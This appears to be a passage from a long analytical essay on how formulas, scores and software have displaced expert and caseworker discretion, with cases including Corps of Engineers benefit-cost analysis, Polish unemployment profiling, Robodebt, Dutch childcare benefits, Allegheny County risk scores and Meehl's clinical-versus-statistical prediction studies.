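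The order of events supports Porter's theory. The Corps refined its methods when someone with power challenged them. If it had mainly wanted better forecasts, it would probably have refined them whenever finished dams turned out less useful than promised. However, the Corps' budget was also growing fast in these years, and an agency that compares hundreds of projects might want standard methods even if everyone trusted it.

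### Experts who kept their discretion

Some experts successfully resisted similar demands. In nineteenth-century Britain, some life insurance companies collected premiums for years and then failed, leaving customers with nothing. A parliamentary committee asked experienced actuaries how the government could tell whether a company was sound. They replied that no set procedure would work, because soundness depended on judgment and discretion, and that uniform rules might only produce "uniform errors". One of them, Charles Ansell, had told an earlier committee that he feared the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant young mathematician with no experience of insurance.

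The actuaries kept their discretion, but experts who are trusted don't always deserve that trust. The actuaries' argument may have been right, but they also had an interest in making it. Jerome Ravetz notes in *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), his review of Porter's book, that they also wanted to avoid alarming the public by being too open. He sees the same closed and informal style of regulation in Britain's handling of mad cow disease, when the government failed even to create a database of affected herds.

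French state engineers are a more complicated case. They helped decide which railways the government should fund, and Surfing Complexity counts them among the experts whom politics forced to calculate. But Hagendijk, in another review of the book, reports that they successfully resisted turning their judgment into fixed rules, and that Porter attributes this to their position as an elite within a centralized state. Many had studied at the École Polytechnique. According to *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*, the school, founded in 1794, gave the state's engineers a collective identity they had lacked. The two reviews are compatible if the engineers calculated a great deal but kept the authority to decide what their calculations meant.

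The French also had the theory first. In 1844 Jules Dupuit, a French state engineer, worked out how to measure the benefit people get from a bridge or canal beyond what they pay to use it. His idea later helped form the basis of cost-benefit analysis, but French officials did not make it a routine test. The Americans made comparing costs and benefits a rule long before they had a good theory for doing so. Who had the method first therefore does not explain who adopted it.

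These cases suggest that an institution gives up discretion when outsiders distrust its judgment and have enough power to demand an explanation, and its experts lack the standing to refuse. The Corps met all three conditions by about 1940. The actuaries faced distrust and a powerful parliament, but they had enough standing to persuade it to leave them alone. Scientists seem to fit this pattern too. Porter observes that strict rules of method are most common in weaker and more exposed disciplines, and Ravetz describes high-energy physicists as relying heavily on personal knowledge of which colleagues to believe.

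The condition is easy to fit to cases after the fact, though. Standing is hard to measure, and a historian who already knows that the actuaries won may conclude that they had plenty of it. A better test would rank several professions by public trust in advance and then see which lost their discretion. Still, the condition offers a plausible prediction that caseworkers in the child-welfare office will be much less able than surgeons to refuse a score, because they have little prestige and their mistakes are widely reported.

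### Judgment inside the Corps' numbers

An important objection to treating the Corps as a case of numbers replacing judgment is that its numbers were themselves the product of judgment and bargaining. According to Ravetz, small and large farmers on the Kings River backed different agencies and manipulated the analyses to suit their interests. Porter himself writes that accountants' routine-looking calculations conceal many acts of judgment, and that following a rule is always a matter of degree.

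The choice of a discount rate shows how much judgment a calculation can contain. Most of a dam's costs come early, while its benefits arrive over decades, so analysts reduce future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and will bring benefits of $6 million a year for 50 years. At a rate of 3 percent, those benefits are worth about $154 million today, and the dam easily passes with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.54. If analysts change only the rate, to 7 percent, the benefits are worth about $83 million and the dam fails with a ratio of 0.83.

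The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2016) found that projects Congress had already authorized might not get construction funding if their benefit-cost ratios were too low at the executive branch's 7 percent discount rate. Part of the disagreement over the rate is technical, since economists can study what the money would earn elsewhere. But the agency's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate* describes large water projects as involving trade-offs between current and future generations, and market studies can't determine how much people today owe to those born 40 years from now.

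Smaller choices also leave room for judgment. In 2002 the Corps' guidance valued a day of ordinary outdoor recreation at between $2.90 and $8.69, and analysts chose a figure in that range by scoring the quality of the experience on a point system. An analyst who gave a lake the highest score would value a day there about three times as highly as one who gave it the lowest.

Politicians understood that whoever controlled the method could strongly influence the results. In 1966, 16 members of Congress wrote to President Johnson about the Corps' standards, and the White House was proposing to let a new Secretary of Transportation rewrite them, according to documents published by the Eno Center for Transportation. Calculation also did not always calm disputes. In a long fight over flood control in Washington state's Chehalis Basin, benefit-cost analysis failed to end the deadlock and contributed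 to it, according to the Cato Institute.

So the argument's first premise, that institutions stop exercising judgment on whatever their numbers cover, overstates what happened at the Corps. Much of the judgment moved to the people who chose the values and rates used to calculate benefits. A local engineer could once have recommended a levee because he thought the town deserved protection. Later he had to express that reason as a benefit, using their values and rates. Residents would have found it harder to see that those people had made a judgment, or to argue with them about it.

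How much the engineer lost depends on whether the ratio was a rule or one input to the decision. In 1996, eleven economists, including Kenneth Arrow, recommended that agencies carry out benefit-cost analyses but not treat the results as binding. Under their proposal, an agency could go ahead with a plan whose costs far exceeded its benefits if it explained why. The National Research Council criticized the 1936 law for making the Corps use the test as a strict rule, because a ratio can hide who gains and who loses, how uncertain the estimates are, and which effects have no sensible price. But even the strict rule only eliminated projects, and Congress still had to choose among those that passed.

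The history does not show whether the engineers' own ability to judge had eroded, because the Corps went on using the ratio.

### What a common scale leaves out

The best-known account of commensuration is *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens define it as turning different qualities into a common metric. People do this when they put a town's safety, a fishing trip and a ton of freight on one scale, which makes differences in kind look like differences in amount. This lets people compare many things quickly and can force them to notice costs they had been ignoring. But it also changes which objections count as reasonable. A homeowner can argue that the scale gives her home too low a value, but if she argues that her home doesn't belong on the scale, she may seem to have misunderstood the question.

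Espeland studied such a case in Arizona, where the federal government planned a dam that would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation. The Yavapai who lived there refused to accept that money could make up for the loss of their land. For them, agreeing on a price would have meant giving up part of what made them Yavapai. The government eventually abandoned the dam. Espeland also credits some of the analysts, whose systematic comparison of the dam with its alternatives helped to defeat it.

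In *The Limits of Data* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws on Porter to argue that institutions find common scales useful because data has to make sense to strangers. A professor who writes comments on a student's essay can rely on months of shared conversation, and can judge a future nurse's essay differently from a future journalist's. A law school's admissions office could not do much with a thousand pages of such comments, but it can average letter grades in a second because they leave out everything that only the professor and the student would understand. When Nguyen enters grades, he also gets a blank box for notes. The system stores these notes but cannot add them up, so they rarely reach anyone who makes decisions.

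Older measures of land show the same trade-off. A hide was the amount of land that could support an average family, so a king who gave each of his soldiers a hide would have treated them roughly equally. Giving each soldier ten acres could have been much less equal, because ten acres of fertile valley are worth far more than ten acres of desert. But anyone with the right equipment can measure an acre, while only someone who knew the local soil, rivers and game could say how big a hide was, and an official in a distant capital could not check their answer.

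Large organizations have a reason to prefer numbers even when nobody distrusts anyone, because they need portable data to pass information between people who have never met. Porter's phrase for quantification, "a technology of distance", fits this explanation as well as his theory about distrust. Size and distrust often go together, since people tend to trust those they know, but they suggest different remedies. An institution might recover some discretion by earning a better reputation if the cause is distrust, but that would not help much if the cause is size. The size explanation may apply less to language models, which can read a thousand pages of comments, if they do not need people to strip out the context first.

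The historian Lorraine Daston describes a related change in rules. In *Rules* (2022), she contrasts "thick" rules, which come with examples, exceptions and an expectation that people will use discretion, with "thin" rules, which a person can follow without interpreting them. The Rule of Saint Benedict, which governs life in a monastery, is thick. It covers meals and sleep in detail but repeatedly lets the abbot adjust them, for example for a monk who is ill. Thin rules became more common over the last few centuries. According to Nguyen, Daston thinks they were originally meant to make labor cheaper, since an employer could replace a skilled specialist with someone who only had to follow instructions. Daston mainly warns that thin rules work well only while circumstances stay much the same.

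Nguyen uses the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood, 0.08 percent in most of the United States, as an example of mechanical objectivity that falls short of accuracy. Some people are too impaired to drive safely below 0.08 percent, while others can drive safely above it. A perceptive police officer who watched a driver for ten minutes might sometimes judge impairment better than a breathalyzer.

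But the cruder standard may still be the better one. Officers make hundreds of thousands of these decisions, and many officers are not especially perceptive. An officer's impression might depend on the driver's accent, skin color or politeness, and a driver who disagreed with it would have little chance of proving it wrong. With a breathalyzer, he can ask for a second test. He can also plan his evening around a limit he knows in advance. And the limit satisfies Daston's condition, because the effect of alcohol on the body does not change much from year to year. A limit for cannabis works less well, since the amount of the drug in someone's blood is a poor guide to how impaired they are.

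Setting and enforcing a legal alcohol limit still requires judgment. Legislators had to choose the threshold, and Utah's chose 0.05 percent rather than the 0.08 percent used in other states. In most states, prosecutors can also charge a driver who is below the limit if they have other evidence of impairment. A thin rule is easiest to defend when the cases are numerous and similar, when the people who apply it might be biased, and when someone can still deal with the exceptions. Decisions about whether to send a caseworker to a hungry child's home meet some of these conditions, but those cases vary much more than drunk-driving cases do.

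### When a measure becomes the aim

Nguyen's *Value Capture* describes how people who use numbers can lose sight of what the numbers are for. In value capture, a simplified version of a value comes to dominate people's decisions without being adapted to their situation, sometimes before they have worked out values of their own. Nguyen tells of a couple on a European vacation who turned down operas and dinners because they had not yet reached the step goals on their fitness trackers.

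A person can use a simple measure without value capture. She can aim for 10,000 steps a day, ask after a few months whether it has made her healthier, and stop if it has not. She still judges the measure by her own idea of health. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy.

Value capture also differs from Goodhart's law, usually summarized as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships tended to break down once governments relied on them for control. Porter describes the same effect in *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin. He explains that a decent but imperfect indicator can perform terribly when people are rewarded for conforming to it. If a school district fires teachers whose pupils get low test scores, some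 teachers will find ways to raise the scores without teaching the children much.

Goodhart's law is about damage to a measure, while value capture is about a change in what people want. Either can happen without the other. A teacher who coaches her pupils for a test only to keep her job makes the scores less informative, but she may care about education as much as ever. The couple's trackers kept counting steps accurately even as what the couple wanted changed. An institution might repair a damaged measure with better auditing or a less predictable test, but these fixes would not help people who have forgotten why they wanted the measure, and might even make things worse by giving them more confidence in it.

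*U.S. News & World Report* magazine's rankings of American law schools have had both effects. Nguyen's main evidence is Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of the rankings, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Before the rankings, he writes, some schools concentrated on research, others on corporate law, and others on serving poor communities nearby. Applicants had to learn about these differences and think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. The ranking formula gave most weight to students' grades, their admission test scores, and how many graduates found jobs. A school that spent its money on a local legal clinic could fall in the rankings and then lose donations and applicants, so most schools changed their priorities.

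The schools were often responding to incentives. Some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates to raise their employment figures, as Goodhart's law predicts. A dean who approved such a scheme might have privately despised the rankings. Nguyen finds clearer evidence of value capture among applicants. Espeland and Sauder read applicants' online discussions and found that most seemed to care about the rankings directly, and to assume that the aim was to get into the best school and that the magazine's rankings determined which school that was.

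This evidence suggests value capture, but it does not fully rule out that applicants were choosing sensibly. Employers consider the rankings too, as Nguyen acknowledges, so an applicant who wanted to defend tenants might rationally choose the highest-ranked school that accepted her. People who discuss applications online may also care more about status than other applicants do. A stronger test would be to offer applicants a lower-ranked school that better served their stated goals, including their job prospects, and see how many still chose the higher-ranked one.

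Nguyen's example of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, partly avoids this problem. The committee that produced it warned at length that it was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the warnings and worked hard to move up, even though no concrete reward depended on their rank. Prestige is a kind of reward, but the ranking probably wouldn't bring prestige unless people had already begun to treat it as what mattered.

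In what Nguyen calls application capture, people in an institution describe their values as before but use a metric whenever they have to apply them. A county manager might sincerely say that her office exists to keep children safe, but judge its year entirely by the share of high-scoring families that received a visit. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks something similar happened to public policy in general. He argues that policymakers first committed themselves to quantification, and only then came to define well-being largely in terms of things that are easy to measure, such as prosperity and health.

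Nguyen's 2026 book *The Score* asks why scores make games more enjoyable but often make work and education worse. Part of his answer, which he developed in earlier writing, is that a game's goals are temporary. A player can care intensely about winning for an hour and then stop, which a student cannot easily do with her grades.

A skeptic could object that people often choose a metric because they want it to change them, as when someone buys a fitness tracker to overcome laziness. Nguyen grants that this can seem to increase their autonomy. The values that a metric replaces may also have been less rich than they appeared. A law school might have used its distinctive mission to justify whatever its professors liked to do. And a ranking gives an applicant whose parents never went to college some of the information that a judge's daughter can get from her parents. These objections weaken the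 claim that value capture is always harmful, which Nguyen does not make, but they do not show that value capture is rare.

Law schools also recovered some of their independence. In November 2022, Yale and Harvard announced they would stop giving data to the magazine, and many other leading schools followed. Yale's dean complained that the rankings discouraged schools from supporting students who wanted public interest careers. The magazine kept ranking the schools but changed its formula. After more than 30 years of rankings, at least some schools could still judge them by their own values. Yale was probably able to act early because it had always ranked first and, like the British actuaries, had enough prestige to refuse.

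### Numbers as a check on favoritism

Democratic governments have a good reason besides accuracy to want numbers. Someone who has to ask an official for help is in a weak position if everything depends on the official's judgment. Porter, who is often skeptical of quantification, warns against idealizing a welfare system in which a few people hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Even if they mean well, they may respond most to the suffering of people near them, and those who seem different are likely to do worst. A fixed rule enforces a kind of equality because nobody can get special treatment.

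The Corps' history supports this argument only in part. Before the benefit-cost test, a project's chances depended heavily on who represented the district. Porter has called the 1936 law a heroic effort by Congress to control its own bad habits. *The Political Economy of Pork* compares the Corps' proposed projects with the funding recommendations of three institutions, and tries to estimate which projects would have gone ahead without pressure from congressional committees. It finds that political favoritism was real and expensive, but that economic efficiency and fairness were also major factors. Officials might have cared about efficiency without the test, so the study does not show that the test was responsible, but it is evidence against the idea that the numbers were only a disguise for politics.

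Rules that prevent favoritism can also prevent officials from using their expertise. Nguyen, drawing on the work of the sociologist Jennifer Lena, recounts how members of Congress who worried about nepotism in the National Endowment for the Arts pressed it to justify its grants by ticket sales. Ticket sales are easy to understand and hard for an official to manipulate to help a friend, but they are a poor guide to whether a new play is good. Whether it was wise to reduce the risk of favoritism by accepting a greater risk of misjudging art depends on how corrupt the old system was.

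Porter prefers rules that professionals can temper with discretion. But an expert who can make exceptions for good reasons can also make them for friends. Requiring experts to record their reasons would help if someone reads those records.

Published numbers also give outsiders something to challenge. The railroads could not have examined an engineer's intuition about a canal, but they could ask how he had forecast the freight, and they could afford their own experts. A family with a risk score of 7 usually cannot afford experts, and if nobody tells them about the score, they will not know to challenge it.

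## Where discretion went when software entered government offices

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the officials who handle individual cases, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, make policy as well as carry it out. A legislature can promise benefits to people who are unfit for work, but an official has to decide whether a man with a bad back is unfit. Thousands of these decisions add up to the policy that citizens experience.

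Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how the Dutch student grants office gradually lost the officials who had once decided whether each applicant was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how large it should be. These officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They could decide that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

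Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. To print standard decisions, they had to sort cases into standard categories, and standardizing each step forced them to standardize the one before it. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks only typed in students' forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected to the computer's decision. Later, students began entering their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. The office was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which most staff design and maintain systems and nobody handles routine cases.

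Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offense, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who turn laws into software, because they have to decide what vague terms mean. The designers of the student grants system, for example, interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. However, designers exercise this discretion over whole categories of cases. A designer can decide how to treat missing speed limit signs in general, but never considers whether a particular driver could have known the limit.

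The two authors limited their claim to large offices that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Child welfare is probably closer to those fields.

### Does software remove discretion or hide it?

The curtailment thesis is the view that technology takes choices away from frontline staff. The rival enablement thesis is that technology also gives staff new information and new ways to influence a result.

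Riley (2024) found a good deal of support for the second view in *Overriding (In)justice*. She interviewed 74 people involved in American pretrial services, most of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers calculate a defendant's risk score before a judge considers bail. Officers can override the tool's recommendation if they explain why in writing, but many also influence the score itself. One factor in the score is whether the defendant is employed, which officers' training defines as working at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the job was on the books, because he thought the question was really about how a person spends his time. Another officer could reasonably score a defendant with an off-the-books job as unemployed.

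The two views are compatible if software removes choice from the final decision but leaves it in the data entry. Discretion then survives but becomes harder to supervise, because a manager can read a written override but can't tell why somebody ticked a box.

Partial automation may be worse than full automation or none. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research on expert systems, which found that most errors occurred when the system covered only part of a decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest.

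### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a 24-question form to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". Software filled in eight answers from existing records, and a counselor entered the rest during an interview. Each answer earned points. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of training and subsidized jobs, while those in the third lost access to almost all of it. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2 percent of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

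Before the reform, counselors made the main value judgment. The law gave priority to groups that covered about 90 percent of the unemployed, but fewer than 13 percent received any active help, so counselors had to choose whom to help.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, used internal documents and interviews to find out who then made that choice. Officials from the labor ministry and staff from selected job centers chose the questions and points in discussions among themselves, and later brought in a statistician to fine-tune the formula. This differs from Bovens and Zouridis's account, which suggests that the choice would fall mainly to programmers. Under the law, help was supposed to suit each person's needs, but the ministry wanted 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others, and its team adjusted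 the formula to produce those shares on trial data. The ministry later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 percent, a change it expected to affect hundreds of thousands of people. It did not tell parliament or the public about either target.

Counselors could change a profile but rarely did. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a ministry figure showing that counselors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, although 49.3 percent of counselors had changed at least one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share of profiles changed below 4 percent.

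Counselors had reasons other than deference to leave a profile alone. They had to justify any change in writing, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. The average counselor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, argues that such conditions affect how well staff oversee a tool, and that earlier research paid too much attention to the limits of human thinking.

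Counselors also used their judgment before the software calculated anything. The form listed 22 obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness. One counselor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was that employers wanted an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The 0.58 percent figure therefore understates counselors' influence, though nobody knows by how much.

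In an official evaluation, 44 percent of job center staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The unemployed had no right to appeal, and counselors had instructions not to show them the form. It took a digital rights group, the Panoptykon Foundation, to get the scoring rules released and persuade the country's human rights commissioner to challenge the system. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, but only on the ground that parliament itself should have specified what personal data the tool could use.

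### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a much simpler calculation. Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and their payments depended on that fortnight's earnings. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated a mismatch with their fortnightly reports as evidence of a debt.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, and reported all of this correctly. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she seems to have hidden income and to owe money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. By then 526,000 people had received debt notices, according to Information Age's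 *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

Staff had previously looked into such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Senior officials and ministers replaced that work with a rule that left people to prove they owed nothing. In effect, they decided that recovering money from some people justified billing many innocent ones, though it isn't clear that anyone ever weighed the two.

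The algorithm's part was limited. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. Clerks dividing by 26 on paper would have made the same error, but they would have produced far fewer false debts, and some would probably have stopped when they saw a payslip. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission called the software "extremely rigid" because it could not depart from its fixed rules.

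The rest was politics and dishonesty. The government adopted Robodebt as a budget measure. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that lawyers told the social services department in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", but that there is no evidence the separate department running the scheme knew of this advice at the time. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of six people it had investigated engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). One had misled officials preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and the other had misled the national ombudsman in 2017, according to *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, a member of parliament.

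People inside the system recognised early that Robodebt was wrong. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, wrote to the head of her department about them in 2017, and the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled against debts based on averaged income the same year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme nevertheless continued until November 2019, three years after heavy public criticism began. These officials could still judge the scheme, but they lacked the power to stop it, and those who had that power did not listen.

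### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and expected them to pay a share. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A gap of a few hundred euros could leave a family owing tens of thousands. The authority wrongly treated many such parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

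From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official to check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International later reported that the official did not learn why the model had chosen a case, which would have made unfair choices hard to notice.

The model influenced whom officials examined, but the penalty came from the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld for years. Politicians had demanded a crackdown after a widely publicized fraud by Bulgarian gangs in 2013. In some of the worst cases, investigators stopped payments to every family that used a suspect childcare agency, which required no model. If the authority had kept the model but asked families to repay only what they owed,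 the model could still have discriminated, but far fewer people would have been ruined.

Here judgments about proportionality had moved up to the authority's leaders and the judges. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the law did leave room to consider whether full repayment was reasonable. The national ombudsman had already criticized the authority's treatment of parents in 2017. A lawyer inside the authority advised it that year to compensate some of them, but her superiors did not act on the advice.

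### Call workers who resisted a faulty score

Staff of the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, departed from their tool much more often than the Polish counselors did. They decide which calls to investigate, and since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores at least 18, the software marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

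For some time, a technical fault fed the model wrong information, often by replacing a family's records with zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been, then examined decisions on 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced.

The workers did respond to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of cases both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among cases that deserved the mandatory label. However, they investigated only 66 percent of the cases that the software labeled mandatory, and 57 percent of those it labeled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, against about 30 percent of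 the others. Those extra investigations were often worthwhile. Caseworkers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 percent of the others.

This is good evidence against the idea that officials stop thinking once they see a number. But workers investigated most of the mislabeled cases anyway. The study also mainly tests prediction. It treats a score as correct if the model would have shown it with the right data, much of which workers could find in the county's records. Noticing that a family's history is missing is different from deciding how much risk justifies a visit. Still, some of the workers' refusals may well have been value judgments, since they also had to consider the county's resources and any recent investigations.

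De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. There is some reason to doubt it, given the separate finding that less experienced hotline staff follow risk scores more closely.

Working conditions probably explain part of the contrast with Poland. The call workers heard the allegation and could look up the underlying records. A Polish counselor with five minutes for 24 questions had little chance to form her own view.

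### Managers who became more predictable

Because the Allegheny data end in 2017, they can't show whether staff would rely on the score more after many years. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) uses a longer record from a large American bank, covering 37,449 ratings of business loans from 2010 to 2018. A formula called a scorecard proposed a risk rating from 1 to 15, and a manager then set the final one. Managers often changed the proposed rating. When the scorecard gave a 9, they kept it 7,671 times, raised it to 10 or 11 in 3,133 cases, and lowered it to 8 or 7 in 1,304.

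Harding and Vasconcelos trained a model to predict the managers' final ratings. It was right 91.2 percent of the time for 2010 and 96.4 percent for 2018, and they infer from the increase that managers were using less discretion. They suggest that the scorecard may have improved, leaving managers with less to correct, or that managers may have come to rely on it more. They cannot tell from their data which happened, and only the second explanation would support the worry about lost judgment.

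Even the decline in discretion is uncertain, because the study measured how predictable managers were and did not count how often they departed from the scorecard each year. Managers who applied their own standards more consistently would also have become easier to predict. A version of the model without the scorecard's rating as an input was almost as accurate for 2018, at 95.8 percent, but its inputs included much of the same financial information. The study also did not consider whether borrowers repaid, so it cannot show whether the final ratings got better or worse.

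### Caseworkers and newer AI

Most of the detailed evidence still comes from scores and fixed rules. The child-welfare experiment *Better Together?*, for example, tested a score. But offices are starting to use language models. In *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight*, Tuite (2026) describes public employment services increasingly moving towards them and asks who then counts as the expert. AUTO-WELF (2025), a European research project on automated welfare, found that caseworkers must keep adapting to new systems and that their tasks and responsibilities often shift as they do. Neither measured whether caseworkers' judgment had declined.

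A language model could solve one of the Polish counselors' problems. It can record that a man is homeless without forcing him into a category such as "too much competition". But if it also fills in the form from the interview, it takes over the step in which Polish counselors and Virginia's pretrial officers kept much of their discretion. A counselor could still correct the form, but with five minutes per person, she might not notice what it left out.

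### Is it a loss if the designers are accountable?

Moving judgment to designers can be an improvement. A parliament can debate one formula and correct a mistake for everyone at once, whereas no minister could have checked thousands of private decisions about cars and sewing. To make this work, Bovens and Zouridis suggested that parliament review how software translates new laws, that agencies publish their decision rules, and that people with unusual circumstances be able to ask for an exception.

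The Polish ministry already answered to parliament, but parliament could not question a quota it did not know about, so publishing the quota would have helped. Publication would have done less in the Netherlands, where the harsh repayment rule was publicly known and judges had repeatedly approved it. Those in charge there failed to take seriously what the rule was doing to families.

Caseworkers see such effects first. A street-level official who finds a rule cruel can sometimes bend it immediately. Once that discretion has moved to the software's designers, she has to persuade someone who has never met the family, and Robodebt shows how completely that can fail. Accountable designers are therefore an adequate replacement only if they hear from caseworkers and have to respond. An office could check this by counting how often caseworkers' complaints have led to changes in the software.

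Some judgments are also difficult to make in advance. Under the Polish law, help was meant to suit a person's needs, which left room for someone to consider that person individually, but the ministry used fixed points and a quota. A right to ask for an exception can restore some individual judgment, provided that the office still employs people who know how to assess such requests. The Dutch student grants office kept a few of these people in its appeals department, but they saw only the students who objected.

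## Which medical judgments formulas replaced, and what was lost

The Dutch student grants office lost something of value only if its officials had judged well, and the student who arrived by car had reason to doubt that they had. Some medical judgments are easier to check. If a doctor says a lump is cancer, a biopsy will show whether she was right. But no test can settle whether an extra year of life in severe pain is worth an operation, because that is a value judgment. Formulas have replaced both kinds of judgment.

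### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert reviews the facts, perhaps talks to colleagues, and forms a view. In the statistical method, a formula turns the facts into a prediction. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formula predicted about as well as the experts or better.

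Later studies mostly supported him. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. Formulas were more accurate in 64, experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a full meta-analysis, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. A tie is still a reason to use the formula if it costs less than an hour of a specialist's time.

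Some clinicians objected that the contests were unfair because many of the experts had only test results or a paper file and never met the patient. The missing information may explain some of the results. Grove and Meehl thought the experts' eight wins came partly from chance and partly from having information the formula lacked. But extra information did not reliably help. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview, perhaps because a vivid impression distracted them from duller but more predictive facts.

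Meehl himself described a situation in which an expert should overrule the formula. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. A doctor can likewise know something rare and decisive that the formula doesn't take into account. But doctors tend to see such exceptions too often, and overrule the formula for patients who turn out to be ordinary.

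The studies also start after someone has gathered the facts. A formula can use a patient's confusion as a predictor only if a nurse has noticed it and written it down. People are generally good at collecting such information and worse at combining it, and the evidence for replacing their judgment is mostly about how well they combine it.

### Noise

Formulas owe part of their advantage to consistency. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, unlike bias, which pushes judgments in one direction.

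Suppose 30 percent of patients with a certain condition will have a heart attack. If two doctors both put the risk at 40 percent, they are biased but not noisy. If one says 10 percent and the other says 50 percent, their estimates are right on average, but each patient sees only one of the doctors. Statisticians usually measure error by squaring it, and the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. This is 100 for the first pair and 400 for the second, so the pair with no bias does worse.

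One person's judgments can be noisy too. The book describes 22 physicians who read the same 13 angiograms (X-ray images of blood vessels) twice, several months apart. They disagreed with their own earlier readings between 63 and 92 percent of the time. A fixed formula would have given the same answer both times, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different days.

This argument only partly applies to value judgments. Suppose two doctors with similar patients agree that a harsh treatment would add three months of life, but only one recommends it. If they differ because they have listened to their patients, who want different things, the variation is not noise. If they are following their own attitudes to death, a patient's care depends on which doctor is on duty, and a hospital has good reason to object. But squared error can only be calculated against a true answer,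 and there may not be one here.

### Doctors with and without AI

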